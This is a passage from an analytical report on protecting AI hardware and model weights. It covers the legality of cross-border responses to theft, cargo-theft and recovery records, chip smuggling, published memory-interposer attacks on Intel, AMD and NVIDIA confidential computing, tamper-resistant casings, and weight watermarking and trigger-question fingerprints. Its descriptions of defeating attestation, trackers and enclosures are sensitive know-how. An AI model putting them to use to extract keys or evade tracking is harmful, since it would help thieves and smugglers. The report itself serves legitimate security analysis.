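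On the evidence so far, Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objections about exact red lines and attribution fairly well, but those about visibility only partly. Escalation remains the most serious objection. It also weighs most heavily against destroying a stolen machine abroad, because the benefit is much smaller and the risk of retaliation may not be.

### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The two main exceptions are authorization by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. Theft is not an armed attack, however valuable the hardware. A state that bombs a warehouse abroad to destroy stolen accelerators, or sends soldiers to fetch them, therefore breaks the law unless the host government consents, in which case a joint raid is ordinary police cooperation.

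The International Court of Justice ruled on a related case in 1949. After mines in the Corfu Channel damaged two British warships, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters without permission, and Britain argued that it needed the mines as evidence. The court held Albania responsible for the explosions but ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. A wronged state does not gain the right to enter another's territory to collect evidence, and the same reasoning would apply to a stolen server.

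Preventive strikes on a rival's AI project would also be hard to justify under international law. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might develop later. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, so is a threat to use it, so a policy that relies largely on threats could be unlawful too. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through artificial superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and expect norms to change as governments recognise the danger. No treaty or international judgment currently treats the training of an AI model as an armed attack.

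The law gives states more freedom to respond without force. A state may respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as refusing to export more chips. It may also take countermeasures, which would normally be unlawful but are permitted in response to another state's breach of international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state meet its obligations. They should be reversible as far as possible. Before taking them, the injured state normally has to demand an end to the breach and offer to negotiate.

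The conditions on countermeasures fit freezing a state's assets better than destroying a machine. Many governments judge cyber operations by their effects, so one that physically wrecks hardware could count as a use of force. Temporarily disabling the machine is easier to defend, though states disagree about where the limit is. Countermeasures are also lawful only against a state that is responsible for the wrong. If private criminals took the hardware, the injured government has to show that the host state directed them or broke a duty of its own, for example by knowingly letting them use its territory to harm another country.

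Stokes argues that China's alleged record of stealing American technology would legally and morally justify the United States in stealing Chinese AGI. Such a theft is doubtful as a countermeasure, because governments have never agreed that espionage itself breaches international law, and a past wrong does not permit every kind of response.

If foreign soldiers seize a data centre, the state they invaded has suffered an armed attack and may respond with necessary and proportionate force, including against the data centre itself. The laws of war still apply, so the data centre has to be a military objective when it is attacked, and the state has to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including those who depend on the data centre's other services.

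## How often stolen AI hardware has been found

Few owners of stolen hardware can threaten sabotage or send soldiers after it, so they call the police. The police's record of finding stolen hardware is the best guide to how far an owner can rely on recovery, but the evidence is limited. Nobody seems to publish a recovery rate for AI hardware, so any estimate has to combine counts of thefts with individual cases, most of them from press reports.

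### What the counts include

The usual American figures on cargo theft come from CargoNet, a Verisk business that collects theft reports. Verisk (2026) counted 677 incidents in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. These figures cover all types of cargo. Verisk lists enterprise computers and networking equipment among thieves' preferred targets, but it gives no separate total for them and does not report how much cargo the police recovered.

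Of the 767 incidents in the first quarter, 596 were confirmed thefts (Verisk, *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape*, 2026). The losses are also partly estimates. Verisk (2025) explained that it applied average values to incidents with no reported value. If it still does this, a few very large thefts also raise the estimates for thefts of unknown size. The average reported value in the second quarter of 2026 was $564,009, and Verisk says a small number of extreme losses heavily influenced it.

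Other thefts are never counted. In 2025 several experts told CNBC that American cargo losses were close to $1 billion a year or more, while CargoNet had recorded $455 million for 2024 (*Cargo thieves are attacking the U.S. supply chain at alarming rates*, a copy of CNBC's investigation posted by LeonardoBjj). Both numbers are hard to check. Lockridge (2026), writing for the trucking trade, notes that security experts rely heavily on CargoNet because federal data do not exist. The FBI has published a figure of nearly $725 million for 2025, but Fortune (2026) attributes the same number to CargoNet, so it is probably not an independent estimate.

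NBC News counted more than $100 million in computing and related equipment stolen in transit since June 2026. This count is narrower, but it still includes cables, memory modules and routers. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* notes that NBC does not mention GPUs by name, though some of the stolen servers probably contained them. Overhaul, a company that monitors freight, estimates that thieves took more than $150 million of AI cargo in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *В США похитили оборудование для ИИ и дата-центров*. The three counts overlap, so they cannot be added together, and none shows how many accelerators are missing.

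A few loads also account for much of the value stolen. Overhaul puts the price of a leading AI server rack at about $3 million, so one trailer can hold more than $30 million of hardware. Tom's Hardware mentions a $38 million theft in Reno, Nevada, in 2026. Finding one such trailer could change the recovery rate for a whole year.

### How police found what they recovered

Kundu's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* reports that the Cook County Sheriff's Office found two stolen trailers at a truck yard near Chicago in June 2026. The first held about $300,000 worth of copper wire from Alabama. The thieves had replaced its number plate with a stolen one, but a GPS tracker in the trailer was still transmitting and led officers to it. The yard's owner then told them that the same suspects had left a second trailer there a week earlier. It held about $1 million worth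 of data centre equipment from Florida, which IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* identifies as custom-made power equipment. Neither trailer seems to have contained accelerators.

Tracking works best when someone is monitoring it. In September 2025 Overhaul's monitoring centre noticed that a load of computers worth $1.4 million was moving hours before its scheduled departure from a yard in San Bernardino County, California. The company sent the load's live location to the police, who found it in Compton the same day and arrested eight people. Revill's *Overhaul aids law enforcement in $1.4M cargo theft bust* relies mainly on a news release from Overhaul, which has an interest in publicising its successes.

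The tracker's location also matters. Thieves often move goods to another truck soon after the theft, so a tracker on the first trailer may lead only to an empty trailer. Nike avoided this in 2024 by hiding a tracker among the goods in a rail shipment of trainers. Police followed the signal to a rented van in Anaheim and found 1,278 pairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Men charged with stealing 1,200 pairs of Air Jordans from a train* (2024).

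Some stolen hardware has been identified when someone tried to sell it online. Deputies in Texas used an online listing to trace $700,000 worth of stolen Dell servers to a storage unit, according to a local report copied by erek in the forum post *Fort Bend County Deputies Seize $700K in Stolen Dell Servers*. In Brazil, two pallets of NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics cards, worth about $470,000, disappeared from São Paulo's main airport. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* reports that one card was later linked to the theft by a serial number visible in the photographs of an online advertisement, but that the whereabouts of the others remained unclear.

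Ordinary detective work can also find stolen hardware, sometimes just before it leaves the country. In April 2025, Los Angeles police investigating a South American theft ring found $2.7 million worth of stolen bitcoin-mining computers at the city's international airport. The computers were about to be flown to Hong Kong (Witkowski, 2025, *LAPD recovers nearly $4 million in stolen freight*).

Recoveries for the summer of 2026 can be compared roughly with NBC's count of $100 million. Police recovered the two Chicago loads and $550,000 worth of network switches meant for Meta, which together come to $1.85 million, or less than 2 percent of that count. TechSpot mentions another $2.2 million in merchandise that the California Highway Patrol recovered in June. Adding all of it would bring the share to about 4 percent. This is not a proper recovery rate, because police do not announce every find,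 some of these goods may fall outside NBC's count, and investigators may still find more. But an owner would have even odds of getting a load back only if the announced recoveries were a small fraction of all recoveries.

An older case had a similar result. In 2022 the California Highway Patrol arrested five people after a two-year investigation into thefts of more than $9 million in electronics. CBS News' *5 arrested as CHP breaks up $9 million cargo theft operation* reports that officers recovered just over $1 million worth of stolen cargo, about a ninth of the amount stolen.

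Arrests do not necessarily bring the hardware back. Federal prosecutors charged six men in 2025 over thefts worth as much as $22 million, including $7 million in NVIDIA chips taken from a warehouse in Burlingame, California, the night before the chips were due at a Super Micro site. SFist's *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million* (2025) describes the charges and the suspects' methods but does not mention any recovery of the chips.

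### Rammed escorts and false positions

Shippers protect some expensive loads, but thieves have found ways around the protection. NBC described two thefts from June 2026. In the first, a car hit the vehicle escorting a trailer that was carrying $13 million of server equipment to Georgia. The escorts, who included off-duty police officers, had to stop, and the trailer continued without them. In the second, a car hit the escort of a $10 million load of server rack parts going from California to Texas.

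WIRED reported what were probably the same two thefts, though it said the trucks were heading for Southern California. Both WIRED and the broadcaster relied on Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now investigates cargo crime. Pachuca had learned about the thefts from law enforcement, according to Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026), which quotes the WIRED article. WIRED could not confirm the thefts with five police agencies, but two other freight security specialists corroborated his account.

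Investigators think the drivers were working with the thieves, in which case an escort would be of limited use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, both thefts involved carrier registration numbers that had recently changed hands, which lets criminals book freight in the name of an established company.

It is not entirely clear what happened to the $13 million load, but it is safer to count it as missing. Tom's Hardware, citing WIRED in August, says neither of its two trucks had been found. IBTimes UK says only that the trailer went to an unknown destination. Neither article gives a date, place or police statement that would support a recovery.

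The $10 million load was also being tracked through an app, but investigators found that someone had apparently falsified its coordinates. Finance.ua adds that the monitoring system kept showing the planned route for a long time. False positions are worse for the owner than a dead tracker, because a careful monitoring centre will phone the driver and then the police if a tracker goes silent, but has no reason to call if the truck appears to be on schedule. Thieves can also silence trackers with radio jammers, which SFist reports police found in a 2022 raid on the home of two of the men later charged over the Burlingame theft.

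In another case, a driver who had talked his way into the supply chain agreed to let the shipper track his phone. The signal stopped about an hour outside El Paso, Texas. The trailer turned up days later in Irwindale, California, without its 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules, worth a reported $31 million. Tracking a driver's phone is unreliable in these thefts because the driver is often the thief.

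#### The missing Oakland shipment

The largest recent theft that reports link specifically to NVIDIA shows how much time an owner can lose. On 29 August 2026, a truck with a food company's logo collected six pallets in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas, a drive of about three days. It drove south and made several stops, each lasting hours, and investigators lost its trail in San Bernardino County. The buyers noticed in early September that the shipment had not arrived. The police received a report on 13 September, 15 days after the pickup.

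The Los Angeles Times' *$11.4 million in Nvidia cargo reportedly stolen in Oakland heist* (2026) reported no arrests by 6 November. RedState's *$11.4 Million in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026) reported that police had still announced no recovery three days later. They had not confirmed the $11.4 million value or said what kind of NVIDIA hardware was on the pallets, so it may not have been data centre accelerators. The Oakland police received their first report so late that the goods could already have been on another continent, whereas police in the Compton case had a live position on the morning of the theft and found the load within a day.

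NVIDIA products worth $7.5 million that were stolen in 2025 are also still missing, according to N+'s *Roban en California un Cargamento de Chips de Nvidia*. In September 2026, thieves took two trailers, one with NVIDIA's name on it, from a warehouse in Fremont. Police quickly recovered both, but according to RedState they contained about 40,000 pounds of sand.

### Why stolen servers go abroad

Thieves normally have to sell stolen goods at a steep discount. American export controls have reversed this for some AI hardware, because Chinese buyers who cannot get it legally will pay more than the American retail price. An NVIDIA DGX B300, a server with eight accelerators, costs about $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million on the Chinese black market, according to Tom's Hardware. Even servers with the five-year-old A100 accelerator have tripled in price. (Olaf Groth, a professor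 at the University of California, Berkeley, gave ABC News nearly the same two prices for a single "chip", but they fit the whole server much better.)

A smuggler who buys a DGX B300 at the normal price and sells it in China can therefore earn about $550,000 before expenses. A thief, who pays nothing for it, can earn twice that. The price gap also makes stolen hardware harder to recover. Tom's Hardware reports that thieves often have a foreign buyer before they steal the load, so they do not need to advertise it online, and police lose one of the more reliable ways of finding it.

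Scott Cornell, who chairs the American chapter of a cargo security association, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen loads of all kinds end up overseas. There is little public evidence of where stolen AI hardware goes. Freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components suggest many shipments leave the country, but IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established where individual loads went.

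### Smuggled servers and the government's trackers

Smuggling to China appears to be much larger than theft. The estimate of $5 billion to $7 billion in chips smuggled in 2024 is more than 30 times Overhaul's figure for AI cargo stolen in 2026. Smugglers buy their hardware, so the authorities can investigate invoices, export declarations and bank transfers, but often nobody reports the hardware missing.

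In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people connected with Super Micro, including its co-founder, over servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. According to the department, that company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. This sum is the value of the sales, though news reports often give it as the amount smuggled. The department alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants also allegedly used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The department announced charges and arrests, which do not recover servers already in Chinese data centres.

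Authorities have done better when they acted before the hardware left the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 accelerators. Workers had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company. The government seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA hardware and cash. That is nearly a third of $160 million, but the share of hardware recovered must be smaller because the seized total includes cash.

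In a Florida case, the Justice Department charged four people in November 2025 over four planned exports. It said the first two had delivered 400 A100 accelerators to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers with H100 accelerators and 50 separate H200s. The department's announcement did not report that any of the A100s had been recovered.

In August 2025 Reuters, citing people with direct knowledge of the practice, reported that American authorities had also secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of AI hardware they thought likely to end up in China. One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and even inside the servers. One source told Reuters they had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing such trackers.

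Smugglers evidently expect trackers. In a Californian case from the same month, one participant told another to look carefully for a tracker, according to court papers. Hiding several in one shipment makes a search slower and less certain, but a reseller who opens every server can still find them. Reuters' sources described the trackers mainly as a way to gather evidence for prosecutions. A tracker signal from a Chinese city may help convict the exporter, but American agents cannot go there to collect the server.

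### What the chips contributed

The share of recoveries in which the chip itself helped is unknown. In the cases above where reports explain how police found the goods, they did so through a separate tracker, a witness, an advertisement or an investigation. None of the reports describes an accelerator revealing its own location. The closest case is the Brazilian graphics card, but somebody recognized its serial number in a photograph, which did not require the card to be switched on.

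The location signals that investigators mentioned to WIRED might be an exception. Tom's Hardware does not say which components sent them, or whether they came from the hardware itself or from attached trackers. The signals suggested that the goods were abroad, but the article does not connect them with any recovery.

This record provides little evidence about how well location checks by the chip would work, because hardly any of the stolen goods could have used them. Copper wire, power equipment and network switches contain no accelerators. A stolen accelerator cannot respond to a ping until a buyer has installed it, and by then it may well be abroad.

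## Whether encryption and seals hold once the thief has the machine

Police rarely announce that they have recovered stolen AI hardware, so a thief may have months to work on it. Encryption, signed location replies and off-switches will last that long only if a key stays secret or a circuit stays intact. Researchers have attacked some of these protections in laboratories. The US Navy's losses of cipher equipment in 1968 and 2001 show how much a captor can get when a crew has to destroy its secrets in a hurry.

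### Three attacks on server memory

Confidential computing keeps data from the people who run a machine, but Intel and AMD never promised that their server versions would withstand someone who opens the machine. In 2025, two groups of university researchers showed that such a person needs little equipment. All three of their attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory module and its slot. The main processor encrypts protected data before writing it to memory, so only encrypted data passes through the interposer, but the researchers still obtained secrets.

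In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's versions of confidential computing, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. DDR5 is a newer type of server memory than DDR4.

| Attack | Products affected | Reported cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Secrets in SGX memory, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Access to read and change SGX memory |
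| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, one of the two universities that developed the attack. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the interposers in Battering RAM and WireTap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says a hobbyist could build its interposer from second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. That cost would have limited these attacks to well-funded groups, but the newer figures are very small compared with the price of an AI server.

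All three attacks require access to the inside of the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which in practice is not much of an obstacle for someone who has the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail takes three minutes, while the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives a figure of about 15 minutes. Presumably neither figure includes building the equipment or learning to use it, but a thief whom nobody is close to finding would have time for even weeks of preparation.

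*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same design choice. As long as the key stays the same, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Someone who sees the same encrypted value twice therefore learns that the data were the same, and can sometimes work out a secret from such repeats. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this variation to support 1 terabyte.

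Large AI models need the larger memory, so returning to the old design is not an option. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### What the attacks mean for an AI server

TEE.fail's most important result is the theft of attestation keys from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. Someone with such a key can sign a statement that an unprotected computer is a genuine protected one. According to the forum post, the researchers forged a statement with nonsensical contents, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

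NVIDIA's accelerators are affected indirectly, because their confidential computing depends on a protected area in the server's main processor. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge that processor's attestation, they could also present an attestation from an accelerator in a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's checks while running their programs with no protection. NVIDIA's signature was genuine, but it came from an accelerator outside the machine that ran the programs. They did not report extracting an accelerator's own identity key.

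A thief could use a forged attestation to get the key to a stolen server's drives from the owner's key service, but only until the owner removes that server from the list of trusted machines.

A dishonest data centre employee is in a much better position than a burglar. If the server is taken away for a short repair and returned, the owner has little reason to distrust it, and the key service may deliver the key as usual. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the Battering RAM interposer can behave normally at first and start its attack later, so a check when the server starts would not detect it. These attacks therefore threaten owners who rent computers in someone else's building at least as much as those who lose a server to burglars.

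Location checks on smuggled chips depend on the holder being unable to extract the key that signs location replies. NVIDIA burns a different private identity key into each H100 and says it destroys all other copies during manufacture (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). The H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. The 2025 attacks do not compromise this key, but they undermine any location software that relies on accurate reports from the main processor.

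*TEE.fail* also shows why many machines should not share a secret. Participants in the blockchain network Secret all hold the same master key inside protected processors. The researchers obtained that key by attacking a single machine, which gave them the whole network's confidential data. An AI company can give each server its own encryption key, but every server that runs the model still has the same weights, so a thief needs to defeat the protection on only one.

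### What the manufacturers answered

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel repeated its 2021 position that its memory encryption does not cover physical attacks with an interposer. It does not plan to list the two attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel (2025) kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope for SEV-SNP and says it plans no mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

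Intel points to an optional mode on newer processors that checks the integrity of memory and adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Otherwise, it advises customers to find out how well a machine's owner guards it. This is reasonable advice for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, but it doesn't help once a server has been stolen, because nobody is keeping the thief away from it.

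NVIDIA promised more protection. Nertney's white paper lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats that the H100 should resist. The goal is to stop interposers on the server's connections, including those to DDR memory, from leaking data or code. The paper excludes only sophisticated physical attacks and denial-of-service attacks.

NVIDIA can protect only part of the server's data from someone who has the machine. The H100 encrypts everything that enters or leaves it, and varies the encryption with each message so that repeated data look different every time. Encryption of server memory does not vary in this way, and the white paper leaves the protection of data there to the maker of the main processor. Intel and AMD exclude attacks that use interposers, which are devices inserted between the processor and its memory, so none of the three companies reliably protects data in that memory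 from someone who has the machine.

The 2025 edition, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur), adds a direct encrypted connection between processor and accelerator, if both support it. The setup still requires Intel's or AMD's confidential computing. On its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises that applications and data are protected wherever the platform runs, which seems too strong after the TEE.fail attack.

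Outsiders cannot easily judge the security of the accelerator itself. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from fragmentary public information, because only one component, a driver module, was open source. The paper describes weaknesses that were reported to NVIDIA and speculates about parts that could not be tested. Because so little is open to inspection, the lack of a published attack on the accelerator's key is only weak evidence that the key is safe.

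### An AMD secret extracted without touching the hardware

In May 2026 researchers obtained an even more basic secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how they ran their own code on the chip's small security processor, then used flaws in its access controls to read the secret from its fuses, which are tiny elements that the manufacturer sets permanently. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so replacing those keys with a firmware update would probably not help once somebody has the secret.

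This attack needs only software. It affects an older generation, and there is no evidence that it works on NVIDIA's accelerators, which also keep their identity key in fuses. But it shows that a mistake in the surrounding firmware can leak a secret that is very hard to reach with a probe. A thief can also leave a stolen server unpatched and wait for somebody to publish such a mistake.

Researchers cannot repair the processors, so they are trying to establish who has them. Under Sakurai's TEE Anchor, a company that owns a server signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. A customer checks this certificate along with the usual attestation, and the extra check adds about 5 milliseconds. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from another machine cannot impersonate the company's server, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the machine it came from.

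Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot touch the company's own machines, and theft breaks that assumption. However, the company can revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel has proposed a similar certificate of ownership for its processors. Both methods stop a stolen server from passing as a trusted one, as long as the owner notices it is missing.

### What certified casings have withstood

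All of the interposers need access to the memory slot, which a tamper-responsive enclosure is meant to prevent. FIPS 140, the standard for such devices, has four levels. At level 3, a device has to erase its secrets when someone opens a cover or door. At level 4, the protection has to surround the device completely and detect attempts to get in from any direction, and the device must also cope with abnormal temperatures and voltages. A certificate means that the device passed the laboratory's tests, but it gives no estimate of how long the casing would delay a state with its own laboratory.

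Casings at the highest level have a good public record. The best-known failure involved the software of the IBM 4758, a cryptographic device that banks used. In 2002 Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of Cambridge University described how they exploited that software to obtain keys without breaking into the casing. They collected the data they needed in a single ten-minute session and finished the work with a $995 circuit board. An AI server runs far more software than a cryptographic device, so it probably has more software weaknesses that a thief could exploit.

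Certified devices with lower levels of protection have been defeated by physical attacks. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, also of Cambridge, examined two card-payment terminals that were widely used in Britain and had passed official evaluations. Both had working tamper sensors, but the designers had left a connection outside the area the sensors covered. The researchers could reach it with simple tools and record card details and PINs.

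Enclosures closer to the size of an AI server are still experimental. In 2019 Vincent Immler and colleagues reported results for 115 covers that derive a key from their own structure, including results from physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for security comparable to level 3. In 2022 Paul Staat and colleagues used radio waves to protect a standard rack server in a metal case. Under ideal conditions, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick that went 16 millimetres into the case. In a ten-day test with the server running, it reliably detected only a needle 1 millimetre thick that went in 40 millimetres.

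A working server has fans and changing temperatures, which disturb the sensors' measurements. If the designers make the sensors less sensitive to avoid false alarms, a thief can tamper more without being detected. Ten days is also a short test for a machine that may run for five years.

AI servers on sale have little of this protection. According to Nertney, an H100 starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and after a reset it wipes its memory before allowing access to it. In confidential mode it also closes connections that engineers use for debugging. But that mode is optional, and anyone who opens an ordinary server can reach its memory slots. A company can buy level 4 protection for the device that stores its keys, but it cannot yet buy a large AI server with a comparable casing.

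### The USS Pueblo, 1968

North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. The ship carried four types of cipher machine, together with their keys, maintenance manuals and operating instructions, according to the NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969). The crew had about an hour between the first North Korean gunfire and the boarding. They burned papers, threw material overboard and hit the machines with hammers and axes.

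One of the first official estimates, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, relied partly on the Pueblo's last messages. It inferred that the crew had destroyed most of the keys, perhaps all, and as much equipment as possible. After the crew came home in December 1968 and described what had happened, NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, estimated that up to 80 percent of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment aboard were compromised, according to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025). The crew had damaged only 5 percent of the electronic equipment beyond repair or use.

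The cipher machines fared only somewhat better. Crypto Museum describes two KW-7 machines, one of which the crew properly destroyed by removing the circuit boards and breaking their components to pieces. That takes time, and the crew also had many other machines and a lot of paper to destroy. The Black Vault's *USS Pueblo Incident* attributes the incomplete destruction to a lack of effective means. American planners had also rated the mission's risk as minimal, so the ship sailed with far more secret material than its crew could destroy in an hour.

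The Defense Department still thought American communications were safe, because it had replaced the keys immediately. Even if North Korea had captured everything intact, it could read only the few messages to and from the Pueblo. A cipher machine is supposed to stay secure even when the enemy has an identical one, as long as the enemy doesn't have the current key.

Replacing keys does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) separately considers old keys, the keys for January 1968 and reserve keys for later use. The Navy could cancel the reserve keys before anyone used them, but it had already sent messages with the old ones.

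The new keys also had to stay secret, but John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had been selling keys to the Soviet Union since late 1967, and his spy ring continued until 1985. Historians widely suspect that the Soviet Union also got access to the Pueblo's machines. If so, it could use Walker's keys with them, and the Navy's quick replacement of its keys gave much less protection than officials believed. Similarly, removing a stolen server from an AI company's trusted list is not enough if the intruder also has a source inside the company.

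### The EP-3, 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan. The 24 crew members left the aircraft about 40 minutes after the collision, and had spent part of that time trying to stay in the air. They threw some material out, used an axe on equipment and poured coffee into computers. Chinese authorities held the crew for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces.

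According to the *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, the Navy and NSA questioned the crew, examined the recovered aircraft and re-enacted the emergency destruction to test how well it had worked. They then listed the material they presumed China had obtained. Press accounts of the assessment mention cryptographic keys, manuals and computers that showed how the United States processed intercepted signals. The assessors judged individual and crew training deficient. When crews held emergency destruction drills at all, the drills were unrealistic.

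CBS News reported that a Navy inquiry found no fault with the crew's performance but recommended regular destruction drills. Jeffrey Richelson, who wrote several books on American intelligence, called the assessment valuable in The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), but said the intelligence losses may not have been enormous. As on the Pueblo, keys were the easiest part to deal with because NSA could replace them, but China would still know which signals the United States was able to intercept.

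In both cases the assessors treated material as lost unless they had good reason to think the crew had destroyed it. The owner of a stolen AI server should do the same. If a log shows that the server had no usable key when it left the building, the owner can reasonably assume the data are safe. An employee's memory of pressing the right button is much weaker evidence.

The Navy's crews also had to carry out the destruction by hand, one under fire and the other, 33 years later, in a damaged aircraft. Erasing keys is much faster, but someone still has to decide when to do it or set a sensor to trigger it. The Pueblo's crew delayed destruction partly because they hoped the North Koreans were only harassing them, and a data centre manager may likewise hesitate to give up a working cluster, hoping the threat is not serious.

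### How long each secret has to last

Protection that eventually fails can still be useful if the secret has lost its value by then. The four cases below require protection for very different lengths of time.

| What the thief wants to defeat or obtain | What the owner or issuer can do after the theft | How long the protection has to last |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen server's attestation key | Stop trusting that server | Until somebody notices the theft and acts |
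| A smuggled chip's identity key for location replies | Nothing, while the replies still look normal | As long as the chip is worth smuggling |
| A chip's off-switch | Refuse new licences, which helps only if the switch still works | As long as the chip is worth using |
| Decrypted model weights | Nothing that affects the thief's copy | As long as the model is useful or dangerous |

A casing that delays the thief from extracting the attestation key for a week is probably enough if the owner checks every day which servers are missing. Even an hour's delay may be enough if the key service immediately detects that a server has gone offline and requires a person to approve its return.

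Location keys must stay secure for much longer because the person holding the chip hides the diversion. An exporter who does not know someone has extracted the key has no reason to revoke it. Smugglers can still sell servers with five-year-old accelerators, so the key may have to resist attack for at least five years.

Off-switches hinder large-scale smuggling more than small thefts if each chip has to be unlocked separately. Suppose a specialist team needs a week to disable the switch on one chip. It could unlock the eight accelerators in a stolen server in two months, but 10,000 smuggled chips would take it 192 years. If the team found a method that unlocked a whole server in 15 minutes, it could unlock all 10,000 chips, housed in 1,250 servers, in 13 days of continuous work. Petrie's security blocks are meant to rule out such a shortcut. A seal too weak to protect one very valuable secret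 might still make large-scale smuggling unprofitable.

An attacker who wants a model's weights needs to succeed only once. They can spend months on a single server, and can practise beforehand on identical ones bought legally. A casing that only slows the attacker down has to hold until the model is obsolete. That might not be long if the attacker is a leading Chinese laboratory. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, and with that gap, a six-month delay would have removed much of the advantage of stealing an American model. A criminal group that could never train such a model might still find it valuable years later, unless an equally capable one had become openly available by then.

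An owner therefore gains more from ensuring that a stolen server never contains both the weights and a usable key than from making the casing take a few months longer to open. Owners can do this for servers in storage or transit, but not for servers that are running the model, so physical guards remain the main protection there.

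## Whether stolen model weights can be traced or recalled

Once somebody has copied the weights, the owner can only look for the copies and try to have them deleted. The owner cannot make the file send a signal or check for a licence, because it contains only numbers and the thief chooses the software that loads them.

### Ways to recognize a copy

Stolen weights are easiest to identify when the thief posts the file unchanged. The owner can compute the file's cryptographic hash and compare it with the original's. A false match is practically impossible, but changing a single number produces a completely different hash, so the check fails if anyone rounds the weights or converts the file to another format.

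Model fingerprints are meant to survive such changes. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes fingerprints a model already has from those its owner writes into the weights.

An owner can hide a message, called a watermark, in a model's weights. Yusuke Uchida and colleagues published an early method in 2017, for image-recognition networks. The owner picks a secret string of bits and, for each bit, a secret list of random multipliers. During training, a small penalty adjusts the weights so that multiplying them by a bit's list and adding the results gives a positive total if the bit is 1 and a negative total if it is 0. To check a suspicious file, the owner repeats the sums and reads off the bits. An unrelated model gets each bit right about half the time, so it would match all of a 64-bit message about once in 18 quintillion tries. But the owner needs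 the file itself, and a thief who only sells access to the model will not hand it over.

Testing a model with planted questions requires much less access. The owner trains the model to give a fixed, odd answer to a few questions that no customer would ask. Anyone who can question a suspect model can then run the test, even through a paid service that hides the weights. But the operator sees the questions and can block them afterwards, so the owner should not use them all on one suspect.

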